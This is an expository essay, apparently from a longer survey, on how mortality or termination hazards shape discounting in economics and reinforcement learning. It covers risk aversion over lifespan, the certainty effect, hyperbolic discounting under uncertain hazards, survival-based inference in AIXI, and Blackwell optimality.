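The weights in the last column depend on when the agent must last act to bring about the result. An orchard that would die without the forester's yearly pruning has a weight of 0.36 in year 50, even if she planted it today and doesn't care who eats the fruit.

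A patient agent with lasting goals prefers to act soon but is willing to wait for results. Suppose the forester can plant now and have 100 trees in year 50, or plant better stock in ten years and have 115 in year 50. She plants now, because the chance that she will die before planting the better stock lowers its expected yield from 115 trees to 94. But if she must plant today and can choose between 100 trees that mature in year 10 and 101 that mature in year 50, she chooses the 101. An economist would estimate her discount rate at about 2 percent by varying only the planting date, but at zero by varying only the date of maturity.

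Survival discounting is therefore correct only for benefits that end with the agent. Bommier makes this restriction explicit by assuming that people don't care about consumption after their death. A different hazard may still apply to the forester's tree. If its only value is the shade it gives people, human extinction would make it worthless.

### Risk aversion about the length of life

The derivation also assumed neutrality to risk about total lifetime utility. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006) showed that economists make this strong assumption whenever they account for mortality in the traditional way, by weighting utility by the chance of survival.

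A person is averse to risk about the length of life if they would rather live for exactly 50 more years than take an even chance of dying now or living for another 100. Bommier models this by adding up the utility of a whole life into a total, U, and applying a concave function φ to it, so that each further unit of utility adds less value than the one before. The model has no pure time preference. If people knew when they would die, they wouldn't care in which year a unit of utility came, because moving it to another year would leave U unchanged.

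This differs from the usual concave utility function, in which each extra unit of consumption within a year adds less utility than the last. For example, a life might have two periods, each of which can go well or badly. In one gamble, a coin flip determines which period goes well, and the other goes badly. In a second gamble, the flip determines whether both go well or both go badly. Each period has an even chance of going well in both gambles, so an agent that adds up utility across periods is indifferent between them, however concave its utility within each period. An agent with a concave φ prefers the first gamble because it avoids the risk that both periods go badly. Death resembles the bad outcome in the second gamble because it affects every later period at once.

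To see what this does to discounting, let

φ(U) = (1 − e^(−kU))/k,

where k is positive and measures the aversion to risk. As k approaches zero, φ(U) approaches U, and the agent becomes risk neutral. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same function for risk-averse machine learning. Suppose the agent receives a constant flow of utility u and faces a constant hazard h in continuous time.

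How much is a small extra unit of utility at time t worth? It raises the total only in lives that last beyond t. A life of length T has a total of uT, and a small addition to that total is worth φ′(uT) = e^(−kuT). The probability density of dying at T is he^(−hT). Adding up the lives longer than t gives

∫ₜ^∞ he^(−hT)e^(−kuT) dT = [h/(h + ku)]e^(−(h + ku)t).

The fraction in front is the same for every t, so a unit at time t has the weight e^(−(h + ku)t) relative to a unit now, and the effective discount rate is h + ku. If the hazard h is 2 percent a year, u = 1 and k = 0.02, the effective rate is 4 percent a year, twice the rate from survival discounting alone.

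The extra discounting arises because the agent receives late payoffs only in long lives, which already have high totals. It receives early payoffs in short lives too, where an extra unit does the most good. Bommier compares early consumption to partial insurance because it protects a person against a life that is both short and poor.

The term ku doesn't shrink as the hazard h falls, so a hazard of 0.1 percent still gives an effective rate of 2.1 percent. A lower hazard makes death less likely but increases what it would destroy, because the agent can expect to live for another 1/h years, and in this model the two changes cancel exactly.

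That result is hard to believe for very long lives. With a hazard of 0.01 percent, the agent can expect to live for 10,000 years, yet its effective horizon is still about 50. It has only a 1 percent chance of dying in the first century, but lives that short account for 87 percent of the value it places on an extra unit today. The agent would also consider 35 certain years about as good as an even chance of dying now or living forever. The exponential form of φ causes these extremes, and other concave functions give different patterns. Bommier (2006) found that with realistic mortality rates, an exponential φ leads to roughly exponential discounting and a hyperbolic φ to roughly hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay.

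The formula also makes the value of termination relevant again, even though the agent can't affect its hazard. The rate contains u, which measures how much better it is to be alive than dead, so adding a constant to u changes the rate. If life is worse than death, u is negative and the agent discounts by less than the hazard. With h at 2 percent, k at 0.02 and u at −0.5, the rate is 1 percent. Long lives then have the lowest totals, so the agent values relief most in those lives.

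Su and colleagues conclude that modelers should not use a discount factor to represent random termination when the agent is risk averse. They compare two processes that each cost 0.2 units per step. The first continues forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. The second is undiscounted and has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each step. A risk-neutral agent values both at −2. The first involves no risk, so its value stays at −2 for any degree of risk aversion. The second gets worse as risk aversion rises, because the costs might continue for a long time. By their exponential measure, it is worth about −2.9 when the risk-aversion parameter is 0.3, and −6.1 when it is 0.5.

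An agent that maximizes expected discounted utility will always prefer a gamble on the date of a prize to a certain date with the same average delay. At a 2 percent hazard, for example, a prize in year 50 has a weight of 0.36, while an even chance of getting it now or in year 100 has an average weight of 0.57. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that when DeJarnette and colleagues gave people five choices of this kind, only 2.9 percent chose the riskier date every time. Another 12.4 percent always chose the safer date, and the rest chose the riskier date in some questions and the safer date in others. So the standard formula describes people's choices about risky dates badly, even when death isn't involved.

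### Telling risk aversion from time preference

Choices between dated payoffs can't separate ρ from h, and risk aversion makes the problem worse. An effective rate of 4 percent could be a 2 percent hazard plus 2 percent pure time preference, or the same hazard plus a ku term of 2 percent. Bommier proves a much more general result. If everyone faces the same mortality rates, and these are always above zero, his model can reproduce to any degree of accuracy the choices of any consumer who discounts for survival and non-negative time preference.

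Fair annuities no longer fully cancel the effect of h on spending. An annuity pays nothing to the estate after death, and a short life still has a low total. A patient, risk-averse consumer with u above zero will therefore spend more in early years even if annuities are fair and the interest rate is zero.

The two explanations do differ in how a change in mortality affects the discount rate. In the standard model, an increase in the hazard at age 60 raises the discount rate at 60 by the same amount and affects no other age. In Bommier's model, for a risk-averse person who values being alive, the increase raises the rate at 60 in proportion and lowers it at every earlier age. A 40-year-old who is less likely to live past 60 has less to lose by dying at 40, and so less reason to consume early as insurance against that death.

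Bommier calculated how far the models' discount rates would diverge for Americans aged 30, assuming a rate of 4 percent in 1937. With the mortality rates of 1960, the discount rate falls to about 3.75 percent in the standard model and to about 2.3 percent in the model with an exponential φ. From 1960 to 2000, it falls very slightly in the standard model but tends to rise slightly in the other, because mortality at 30 changed little while life expectancy grew considerably. These discount rates were calculated from fitted models rather than observed, but they show that the choice of model matters. The usual assumption that mortality explains little of human impatience depends on people being neutral to risk about the length of their lives.

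The evidence for Bommier's model is suggestive at best. He cites two American studies, by Lawrance and by Warner and Pleeter, in which poorer, less educated and Black people had higher discount rates. These groups also have higher mortality, and the differences in discount rates were much larger than the differences in mortality, as one would expect from his model. Poverty could produce the same pattern without any aversion to risk about lifespan, since people who are short of money and can't borrow need cash soon.

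Another test uses what people will pay to reduce their risk of death at different ages. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (Bommier and Villeneuve, 2004) found that a model allowing for risk aversion over the length of life fitted the available data better than the standard model. But by 2007 Bommier thought that estimates of how this value changes with age disagreed too much to settle the question. When he set both models to value a life at $5 million at age 40, the standard model's value at around age 80 was 3.4 times that of his own.

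### How a preference for certainty produces present bias

Bommier's agent still multiplies each outcome by its probability. Many people instead give special weight to outcomes that are certain, which economists call the *certainty effect*. Someone may prefer a sure $100 to a 90 percent chance of $120, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $120 to a 50 percent chance of $100. The second choice only halves both probabilities, which should make no difference to an agent that maximizes expected utility.

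Under a hazard, only the present is certain. In 2008 Yoram Halevy used this to explain *present bias*, the tendency to prefer a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, but the larger one if both are far off. In his model, an agent with no pure time preference gives a payoff at time t the weight g(S(t)), where g converts the survival probability S(t) into the weight the agent uses. The function g leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but may reduce everything between them.

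The effect can be seen in the previous section's agent, which faced a 2 percent hazard, preferred 130 units in year 20 to 100 in year 10, and kept to its plan. Now suppose it multiplies every probability below 1 by 0.8. Today the 130 is worth 69 to it and the 100 is worth 65, so it still plans to wait. If it survives to year 10, the 100 is certain and worth its full value, while the 130 is worth only 85. The agent then abandons its plan and takes the 100, although its hazard hasn't changed and it has learned nothing unexpected.

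Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020) show in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* that, in continuous time with a constant hazard, an agent has present-biased reversals like this one if and only if it shows the certainty effect in its strict form. It has no reversals of any kind if and only if it satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, multiplying the probabilities of two prizes by the same factor never changes which one the agent prefers. The proof works because survival probability falls smoothly from 1 toward 0, so every probability corresponds to some delay. Questions about the chance of a prize can therefore be restated as questions about its date, and vice versa.

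The 2020 paper also corrects earlier work, including Halevy's own, which claimed that present bias and a preference for certainty are equivalent for streams of consumption in separate periods. That work defined present bias by comparing only payoffs one period apart. A preference for certainty does imply present bias in that setting, but Chakraborty and colleagues give a counterexample to the converse, which fails because the one-period definition is too weak.

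If Halevy's explanation is right, present bias should weaken when the immediate payoff is also risky. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested this in 1995 by offering people 100 guilders now or 110 in four weeks. When both payments were certain, 82 percent took the 100. When each had a 50 percent chance of being paid, 39 percent did. A dislike of waiting does not easily explain this drop, since the wait was four weeks in both cases.

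Later experiments also find that certainty affects choices, but their explanations differ. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, varied the risk attached to payments at different dates. Discounted expected utility predicted choices well when all the payments were risky and failed badly when some were certain. They argue that people have a direct preference for certainty, and that prospect theory's probability weighting can't explain their data. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, asked workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks. Workers made this choice both two days in advance and when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain.

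None of these experiments involved a meaningful risk of death. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of dying within four weeks is about 0.15 percent, and the more plausible worry is that the experimenter won't pay. But the size of the hazard may matter little. The agent that multiplies every uncertain payoff by 0.8 does so whether the chance of receiving the payoff is 50 percent or 99.9 percent, so even a tiny hazard makes it present-biased.

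## When the hazard rate is uncertain

The agents so far have known their hazard rates, but most real agents have to guess theirs, because they can't tell how dangerous their surroundings are until something goes wrong. An agent in this position discounts distant payoffs at a lower rate than near ones, even if the hazard itself is constant and the agent is patient and risk-neutral.

### Averaging over two hazards

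Suppose an agent faces a constant hazard of either 1 percent or 10 percent a year and thinks the two equally likely. In continuous time, its chance of surviving t years is the average of two survival probabilities:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.1t).

| Years | Survival if h is 1% | Survival if h is 10% | S(t) | Average yearly rate | Chance that h is 1%, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.4% | 0.52 |
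| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 4.5% | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.9999 |

The average yearly rate is the constant rate that would produce the same S(t). It falls from 4.5 percent over 10 years to 1.7 percent over 100 because the lower hazard accounts for more of S(t) at later dates. If the hazard is 10 percent, the agent will almost certainly be gone by year 100. The weight on a payoff in that year therefore depends almost entirely on the case where the hazard is 1 percent. It is about 0.18, half the 0.37 probability of surviving 100 years at that hazard.

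An agent that averaged the hazards instead of the survival probabilities would discount every date at 5.5 percent. It would give year 100 a weight of 0.004, about 45 times too small. It would also underestimate its effective horizon as 18 years (1/0.055). Its expected lifetime is 55 years, the average of 100 years under the low hazard and 10 under the high one.

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule. If 1,000 agents face each hazard, 905 of the low-hazard agents and 368 of the high-hazard agents are alive after ten years. A survivor therefore has a 71 percent chance of being in the low-hazard group, and its estimate of its own hazard drops from 5.5 to 3.6 percent, even though no agent's hazard has changed.

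In general, the proportional rate at which S(t) falls at a given date equals the hazard the agent would expect to face if it were still alive then. This expected hazard declines at a speed equal to the variance of the agent's beliefs about h, so it stops declining once the agent is certain of h. In this example it approaches 1 percent, the lowest hazard the agent considers possible.

### Sozou's hyperbola

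In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out the case of an agent that considers every possible hazard, with beliefs that follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The probability density of a hazard h is then (1/k)e^(−h/k), so low hazards are the most likely. Averaging the survival probability e^(−ht) over these beliefs gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−h/k)e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1/k + t)h) dh = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

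This curve is a hyperbola. The effective discount rate at time t is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls toward zero. With k at 5 percent, a payoff has half its immediate weight after 20 years, a third after 40 and a sixth after 100. Under a known hazard rate of 5 percent, its weight after 100 years would be less than 1 percent.

Sozou's result drew attention because psychologists already used the same hyperbolic formula to describe impatience. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) cites many experiments in which a hyperbola fits people's choices better than an exponential curve. Sozou's result suggested that people and animals might be allowing for a danger of unknown size. The mathematics is the same whether the danger is that the animal will die or that a raider will take its stored food.

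Other beliefs about the hazard give other curves. If the agent thinks every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, S(t) is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). If its beliefs follow a gamma distribution, S(t) is 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ, where a and b set the distribution's shape and spread. Sozou's exponential distribution is the case where a = 1 and b = 1/k. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that bounded rewards have a finite total value if a is greater than 1, and that the total can be infinite otherwise.

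Sozou's agent is on the wrong side of that line. Its expected lifetime is infinite however large k is, because it gives so much weight to hazards near zero that the long lifetimes they allow dominate the average. It therefore has no effective horizon. This is a good reason to treat the exponential distribution as a convenient approximation rather than a serious description of anyone's beliefs.

### Why the agent can still keep to its plan

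An agent whose discount rate falls with delay won't necessarily change its mind, though people often assume it will. Suppose Sozou's agent, with k at 5 percent, can have 100 units now or 130 in ten years. The 130 is worth 87 to it now, so it takes the 100. If the choice is instead between 100 in year 20 and 130 in year 30, the offers are worth 50 and 52 now, so it plans to wait. When year 20 comes, it will still wait only if it has lowered its estimate of the hazard rate because it survived.

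An agent that updates its beliefs will have a lower estimate of its hazard rate by year 20. Its beliefs about the rate still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean is now k/(1 + 20k), or 2.5 percent. Its chance of surviving another ten years is 0.8, so it values the 130 at 104 and waits as planned. An agent that restarts from its original beliefs values the 130 at 87 and takes the 100. A trader could exploit the second agent by charging it a small fee in year 0 to swap the 100 for the 130, and another in year 20 to swap back.

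Like an agent with a known hazard, the updating agent keeps to its plan because reaching year 20 doubles the value of both offers. When it made the plan, it had already taken into account that surviving would be evidence of a lower hazard.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a general version. His agent spreads its wealth over a life of unknown length and may revise its plan at any time. At time t, it gives consumption at a later date s the weight

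D(s − t) × S(s)/S(t),

where D is the discount for pure time preference, which depends only on the distance between s and t. As t advances, the survival part of every weight is divided by the same number, S(t), so it can't change the order of the options. The values of D do change relative to one another as the dates come closer, unless D falls at a constant rate.

Halevy concludes that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its rate of pure time preference is constant. The theorem does not restrict mortality, so the hazard rate may rise, fall or be unknown. A patient agent, whose rate of pure time preference is always zero, meets the condition. The agent that restarts from its original beliefs does not keep to its plans, because it treats its survival probabilities as if they were D, a function of distance from the present.

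His second theorem states that an agent that keeps to its plans will discount near delays more steeply than distant ones if and only if the hazard it expects falls over time. So finding a declining discount rate on a single day does not show that people will abandon their plans. To show that, a researcher would have to ask them again later. Every experiment on diminishing impatience that Halevy knew of in 2005 had been done at a single point in time.

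Halevy illustrates the point with promises that are either certain to be kept or certain to be broken. Suppose a patient person thinks 15 percent of promises will be broken. The person takes $100 now over a promised $110 in a year, because the promise has an expected value of $93.50. But the person prefers a promised $110 in eleven years to a promised $100 in ten, because the same doubt applies to both. If the $100 is available ten years later, the promise has proved good, and the person still waits for the $110.

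This explanation fits the risk of a broken promise better than the risk of death, since human mortality rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people don't know how frail they are, and that each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. When beliefs about frailty are exponentially distributed, this learning outweighs aging only if the hazard a person initially expects exceeds the rate at which aging raises it. Adult mortality doubles about every eight years, which means it grows roughly 9 percent a year, so a young adult would have to expect a yearly risk of death above 9 percent. Hardly any young adult faces a risk that high, though more widely spread beliefs would lower the threshold.

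Death also looks too rare to explain how much people discount. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from 1 percent at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty. Studies of living people have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 percent. Robson and Samuelson trace part of the gap to dangers that strike many people at once, such as a hard winter. In their model the discount rate can fall with age, but this causes no preference reversals, because a person compares consumption at ages nine and ten the same way whether they are one or five.

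### Two meanings of hyperbolic discounting

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, note that economists use the term for two different patterns. In the first, people choose differently in two separate problems, such as one with payoffs now or in year 10 and another with payoffs in year 20 or year 30. In the second, people change their minds about a single problem as its date approaches. In February, for example, most people would rather do seven hours of tax work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 arrives they tend to put it off. Sozou's model can explain the first pattern but not the second.

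Dasgupta and Maskin go further and argue that Sozou's agent should become more determined to keep to its plan as the date approaches, because its estimate of the hazard has fallen. This is wrong if a single hazard threatens both options, since the agent already allowed for that fall when it made the plan. The two options were worth 50 and 52 units then and are worth 100 and 104 in year 20, which is the same ratio. Dasgupta and Maskin would be right if the two payoffs could disappear separately at the same unknown rate. Seeing both last for 20 years would then be twice as much evidence of a low hazard, and the 130 units would be worth 111 in year 20 instead of 104.

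Their own explanation of reversals relies on uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. Imagine a blackbird that can watch only one bush. Raspberries worth 100 units should ripen on day 10 and blackberries worth 140 on day 20, but on each earlier day either crop has a 3 percent chance of ripening early. Crows may eat the fruit, with a hazard of 5 percent a day. At the start the raspberries are worth 66 and the blackberries 74, so the bird should choose the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened early by day 10, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries only 96, because the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early. A bird that can choose again should then switch to the raspberries. This reversal requires neither a mistake nor pure time preference.

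### Whether people expect rewards to disappear hyperbolically

In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) tested whether people's expectations have the shape that Sozou assumed. They asked 31 students at the University of Tokyo to make hypothetical choices between smaller amounts of money now and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years. The students then stated, as a percentage, how sure they were that they would get the delayed payment.

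The typical stated probability was about 60 percent for a delay of one year. A hyperbola fitted the decline better than an exponential curve, with scores of −14.4 and −6.7 on a measure where lower is better. Among the 26 students with usable figures for both measures, those whose stated probabilities fell faster also discounted delayed money more steeply (rank correlation 0.47, p = 0.016). Neither measure was significantly correlated with how much the students disliked gambles with known odds (0.20 for delay discounting and −0.01 for the decline in stated probability).

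Story and colleagues cite these results as support for Sozou. The results do support his assumption about the shape of people's expectations, but Takahashi and colleagues rejected the stronger claim that doubt about payment explains all discounting. They also measured how steeply each student discounted delayed money relative to the student's own stated probabilities. This measure was not significantly correlated with ordinary delay discounting, and they suggested that plain impatience also plays a part.

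Another difficulty is that, for 16 of the 26 students, the stated probability of receiving the money fell faster with delay than the value they placed on it. According to the fitted curves, these students valued delayed money at more than its amount multiplied by that probability. Impatience and dislike of risk can't explain this, since both would lower the value further. The students may have stated doubts that they had not used when choosing, which is easy to do when the money is imaginary and the question about doubt comes last.

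The shape of the curve is also weak evidence that the hazard is uncertain. Takahashi and colleagues note that a single known hazard produces a similar curve if people perceive time logarithmically, so that an extra year feels shorter when it is further away. Story and colleagues show that someone who faces no hazard but could invest the earlier payment at simple interest would also discount hyperbolically.

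### Learning agents with several horizons

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) uses the same mathematics to model an agent as a collection of "micro-agents," each discounting exponentially with its own discount factor. The collection as a whole discounts hyperbolically because a hyperbola is an average of exponential curves.

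Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) did something similar with a neural network in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their agent learned the value of each action under many discount factors at once and acted on a weighted average of those values. They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent makes a single choice among numbered paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i. The hazard for each attempt is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percent per step, and the agent can't observe it.

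An agent that treated 5 percent as the known hazard would choose path 3, although path 4 has a higher expected reward. Averaging over the possible hazards corrects this. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents that used a single discount factor. This advantage depended on correct beliefs about the distribution of hazards. When the hazards instead came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best single discount factor.

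Fedus and colleagues then tested their agent on Atari video games, where it beat Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned over many horizons and acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well, so the improvement came mostly from learning over many horizons rather than from hyperbolic discounting. This isn't surprising, since a stable video game lacks the unknown hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

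Like the agent that restarts from its original beliefs, this agent applied the same hyperbola afresh at every step, however long it had survived. Pathworld could not reveal this flaw because the agent made only one decision there. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) criticized the method for this reason and proposed an agent whose values and choices depend on how much time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) also lets the agent's policy change over time, and reports that this approach learned faster and earned more reward than one that was not time-consistent.

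### Inferring safety from survival

An agent that updates on its survival lowers its estimate of its hazard rate the longer it lives, even if the true rate is high. After t years, Sozou's agent estimates its hazard rate at k/(1 + kt), where k is its initial estimate. The true rate does not appear in this formula because the agent's only evidence is that it is still alive, and every agent that survives that long has the same evidence.

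Martin and colleagues prove a similar result for AIXI, an idealized learner whose missing probability they interpret as its estimated chance of death. For any dangerous environment, AIXI also considers a safe twin, in which it sees the same things in the same proportions but never dies. Survival is more likely in the safe twin, so each step AIXI survives shifts its belief toward the twin. Only death could shift the belief back, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. If it keeps surviving, its estimated chance of death therefore falls to zero, whatever the true risk.

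Suppose an agent starts out believing it is 1,000 times more likely to be in an environment with a 10 percent hazard per step than in an otherwise identical safe one. If it survives 66 steps, it will consider the two about equally likely. If it survives 132, it will be almost certain that it is safe, even if it is actually in the dangerous environment and still has a 10 percent chance of dying at the next step.

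This inference is sound. If 1,000 agents begin in the dangerous environment and one in the safe twin, about one of the 1,000 will be alive after 66 steps, along with the safe one. A survivor that doesn't know which of the two it is would therefore be right to assign even odds. The theorem describes what the rare survivors of a dangerous environment will believe, and survival can still be good evidence of safety on average.

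Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, since AIXI only ever sees histories in which it lives. An agent that learned nothing from its survival, on the grounds that it could not have observed anything else, would be the one that restarts from its original beliefs, abandons its plans and pays the trader twice. The selection effect is a better reason to distrust an outsider's estimate that relies only on survivors' records.

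How far an agent's estimate of the hazard rate can fall depends on which rates it considered possible at the start. The estimate of the agent with two possible hazards never goes below 1 percent, because that agent has ruled out anything lower. AIXI's estimate goes to zero because AIXI initially gave some probability to a perfectly safe world. Two agents with the same history can therefore disagree about how safe they are, however long they survive.

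AIXI's confidence also applies only to the way it has been acting. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so everything it sees is equally likely whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, and its beliefs about the cliff never change. AIXI has to take risks and survive them to become sure that it can't die.

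## What changes as the hazard falls

An agent that keeps surviving may wrongly conclude that it is safe, but hazards can also really fall. One agent may face a lower constant hazard than another, or a single agent's hazard may decline over time. A lower constant hazard makes a patient agent look further ahead but leaves its expected total finite. A hazard that keeps declining can make the expected total infinite, leaving the agent with no obvious way to rank its options.

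### Lower constant hazards

Reducing a constant hazard h from 1 percent per period to 0.1 percent lengthens a patient agent's effective horizon, 1/h, from 100 periods to 1,000. The same reduction of 0.9 percentage points adds only about one period when the hazard starts at 10 percent.

Longer horizons make slow investments worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit in every period it is alive. It can instead train for 20 periods, earning nothing, and then earn 2 units in every later period. Its expected total is 1/h without training and 2(1 − h)²⁰/h with it, because the agent must survive 20 periods before the doubled income begins. Training gives the higher expected total if (1 − h)²⁰ is more than one half, so h must be below about 3.4 percent.

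| Hazard | Total without training (also the effective horizon) | Total with training | Longest training worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.4 | 6 periods |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 13 periods |
| 2% | 50 | 67 | 34 periods |
| 1% | 100 | 164 | 68 periods |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,960 | 692 periods |

The longest acceptable training is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. By then half of the weight on the agent's future has gone, and doubling the other half only just makes up for the loss. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) instead defines the effective horizon as this halfway point. He adds that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

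Pure time preference limits how far the horizon can grow. If ρ is 1 percent, a fall in the hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lengthens the effective horizon only from 50 periods to 91, and no further fall can take it past 100. Aversion to risk about the length of life has a similar effect, since the ku term in the rate h + ku doesn't shrink with the hazard.

### Long-run averages and the last change of policy

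Multiplying the expected total by h turns it into a weighted average of the payoffs, because the weights h, h(1 − h), h(1 − h)² and so on add up to 1. As h falls, the weights become more even and the early periods count for less. For the agent that trains, this average is 0.72 at a hazard of 5 percent, 1.64 at 1 percent and 1.96 at 0.1 percent. It approaches 2, the agent's long-run income, as the combined weight of the 20 lean periods approaches zero.

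*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) uses this limit for stationary policies, in which each action depends only on the current state. The limit also holds for any stream of payoffs that has a long-run average. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) traces this result to Georg Frobenius in 1880. So if two policies have different long-run averages, a patient agent with a low enough hazard prefers the one with the higher average.

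Average payoffs per period cannot rank two streams that have the same average. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, gives an example in which an agent can receive 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, or can receive some amount c first and then the same alternating payoffs. Both streams average 1 per period even if c is a million, which would certainly matter to a mortal agent. To a patient agent with hazard h, the immediate stream is worth 2/(2 − h) − c more than the delayed one, and this difference approaches 1 − c as h approaches zero. If c is 1.02, the agent should accept the delay once its hazard is below 3.9 percent.

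In 1962 David Blackwell proved that if a decision problem has finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. For a patient agent, this means that once the hazard is low enough, further falls don't change what it should do. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A stationary policy's expected total satisfies a set of linear equations, one for each state, and solving them gives a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor. The difference between two policies' totals is also such a ratio, so unless it is always zero, it equals zero at only finitely many discount factors. There are finitely many stationary policies, so their ranking stays the same above some discount factor less than 1.

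A policy that stays best as the hazard falls toward zero is *Blackwell optimal*. It also has the highest long-run average payoff, but the alternating payoffs show that a policy can have the highest average without being Blackwell optimal.

The possible discount factors therefore divide into finitely many ranges, each with its own best policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. Suppose the agent in the training example can also take a longer course, which lasts 200 periods and lets it earn 4 units per period afterward. If the hazard is above 3.4 percent, it shouldn't train at all. Between 3.4 and 0.38 percent, it should take the short course. Below 0.38 percent, it should take the long course, however low the hazard falls.

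The last threshold may be too low to matter in practice. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) periods, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million periods. Small permanent gains are also worth waiting for only when the hazard is low. If 20 periods of training raised income by 1 percent instead of doubling it, training would be worthwhile only at a hazard below 0.05 percent.

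With infinitely many states, there may be no last threshold. Hutter describes an agent that earns nothing until it collects a single reward, which is worth (n − 1)/n if it collects in period n. Waiting always makes the reward a little larger. Under a hazard of 1 percent the agent should collect around period 10, and under 0.01 percent around period 100. For a small hazard h, the best time is about 1/√h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. With no hazard there is no best time, and an agent that always waits for the larger reward gets nothing.

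### A hazard that declines over time

If the hazard at time t is h(t), the agent's chance of still existing at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral is the cumulative hazard up to time t. Under a constant hazard it grows without limit, so S(t) falls toward zero and termination is eventually certain. In general, survival forever has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard stays below some finite limit, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a study of how new technology affects the risk of human extinction.

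The hazard h(t) = 0.02e^(−0.05t), for example, starts at 2 percent a year and falls by about a twentieth each year. The cumulative hazard approaches 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so the agent's chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. The chance of being alive is 0.69 after 50 years and 0.67 after 100, and it hardly changes after that because nearly all the danger comes early.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) measures such a future in "years at risk." The agent's endless future is about as dangerous as 20 years at a constant hazard of 2 percent a year. In one of the paper's examples, data are stored on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one drive every year and replaces the failures, the data have a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But any constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys all the drives together, however small,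 reduces this to zero. Likewise, if a constant 0.1 percent a year is added to the agent's hazard h(t), so that it declines toward 0.1 percent instead of zero, the agent is certain to die eventually and has a life expectancy of 676 years.

A hazard can also fall toward zero too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. The hyperbolic survival curve S(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which earlier resulted from uncertainty about a constant hazard, also describes an agent whose known hazard at time t is k/(1 + kt). The cumulative hazard is ln(1 + kt), which has no upper limit, so death is certain. Yet the expected lifetime is infinite. With k at 5 percent, the agent can expect to be alive for 36 of the first 100 years, 79 of the first 1,000 and 124 of the first 10,000. Each further tenfold extension adds about 46 years, so the total grows without limit.

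### The condition for a finite total

Suppose a patient agent receives u units a year while it is alive. Its expected total is u times the integral of S(t), the probability that it is alive at date t, over all future dates. That integral equals the agent's expected lifetime, so the expected total is finite if and only if the expected lifetime is.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) imposes the same condition on learning agents whose tasks end at a random time. Whether an agent meets the condition depends on its hazard at late dates.

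| Hazard at late dates | Is termination certain? | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above some positive floor | Yes | Finite |
| Falls like c/t, with c above 1 | Yes | Finite |
| Falls like c/t, with c between 0 and 1, or equal to 1 | Yes | Infinite |
| Falls like 1/t² or faster | No | Infinite |

Growing payoffs make the condition stricter. If the agent's payoff grows by 1 percent a year, even a constant hazard of 1 percent gives an infinite total in continuous time.

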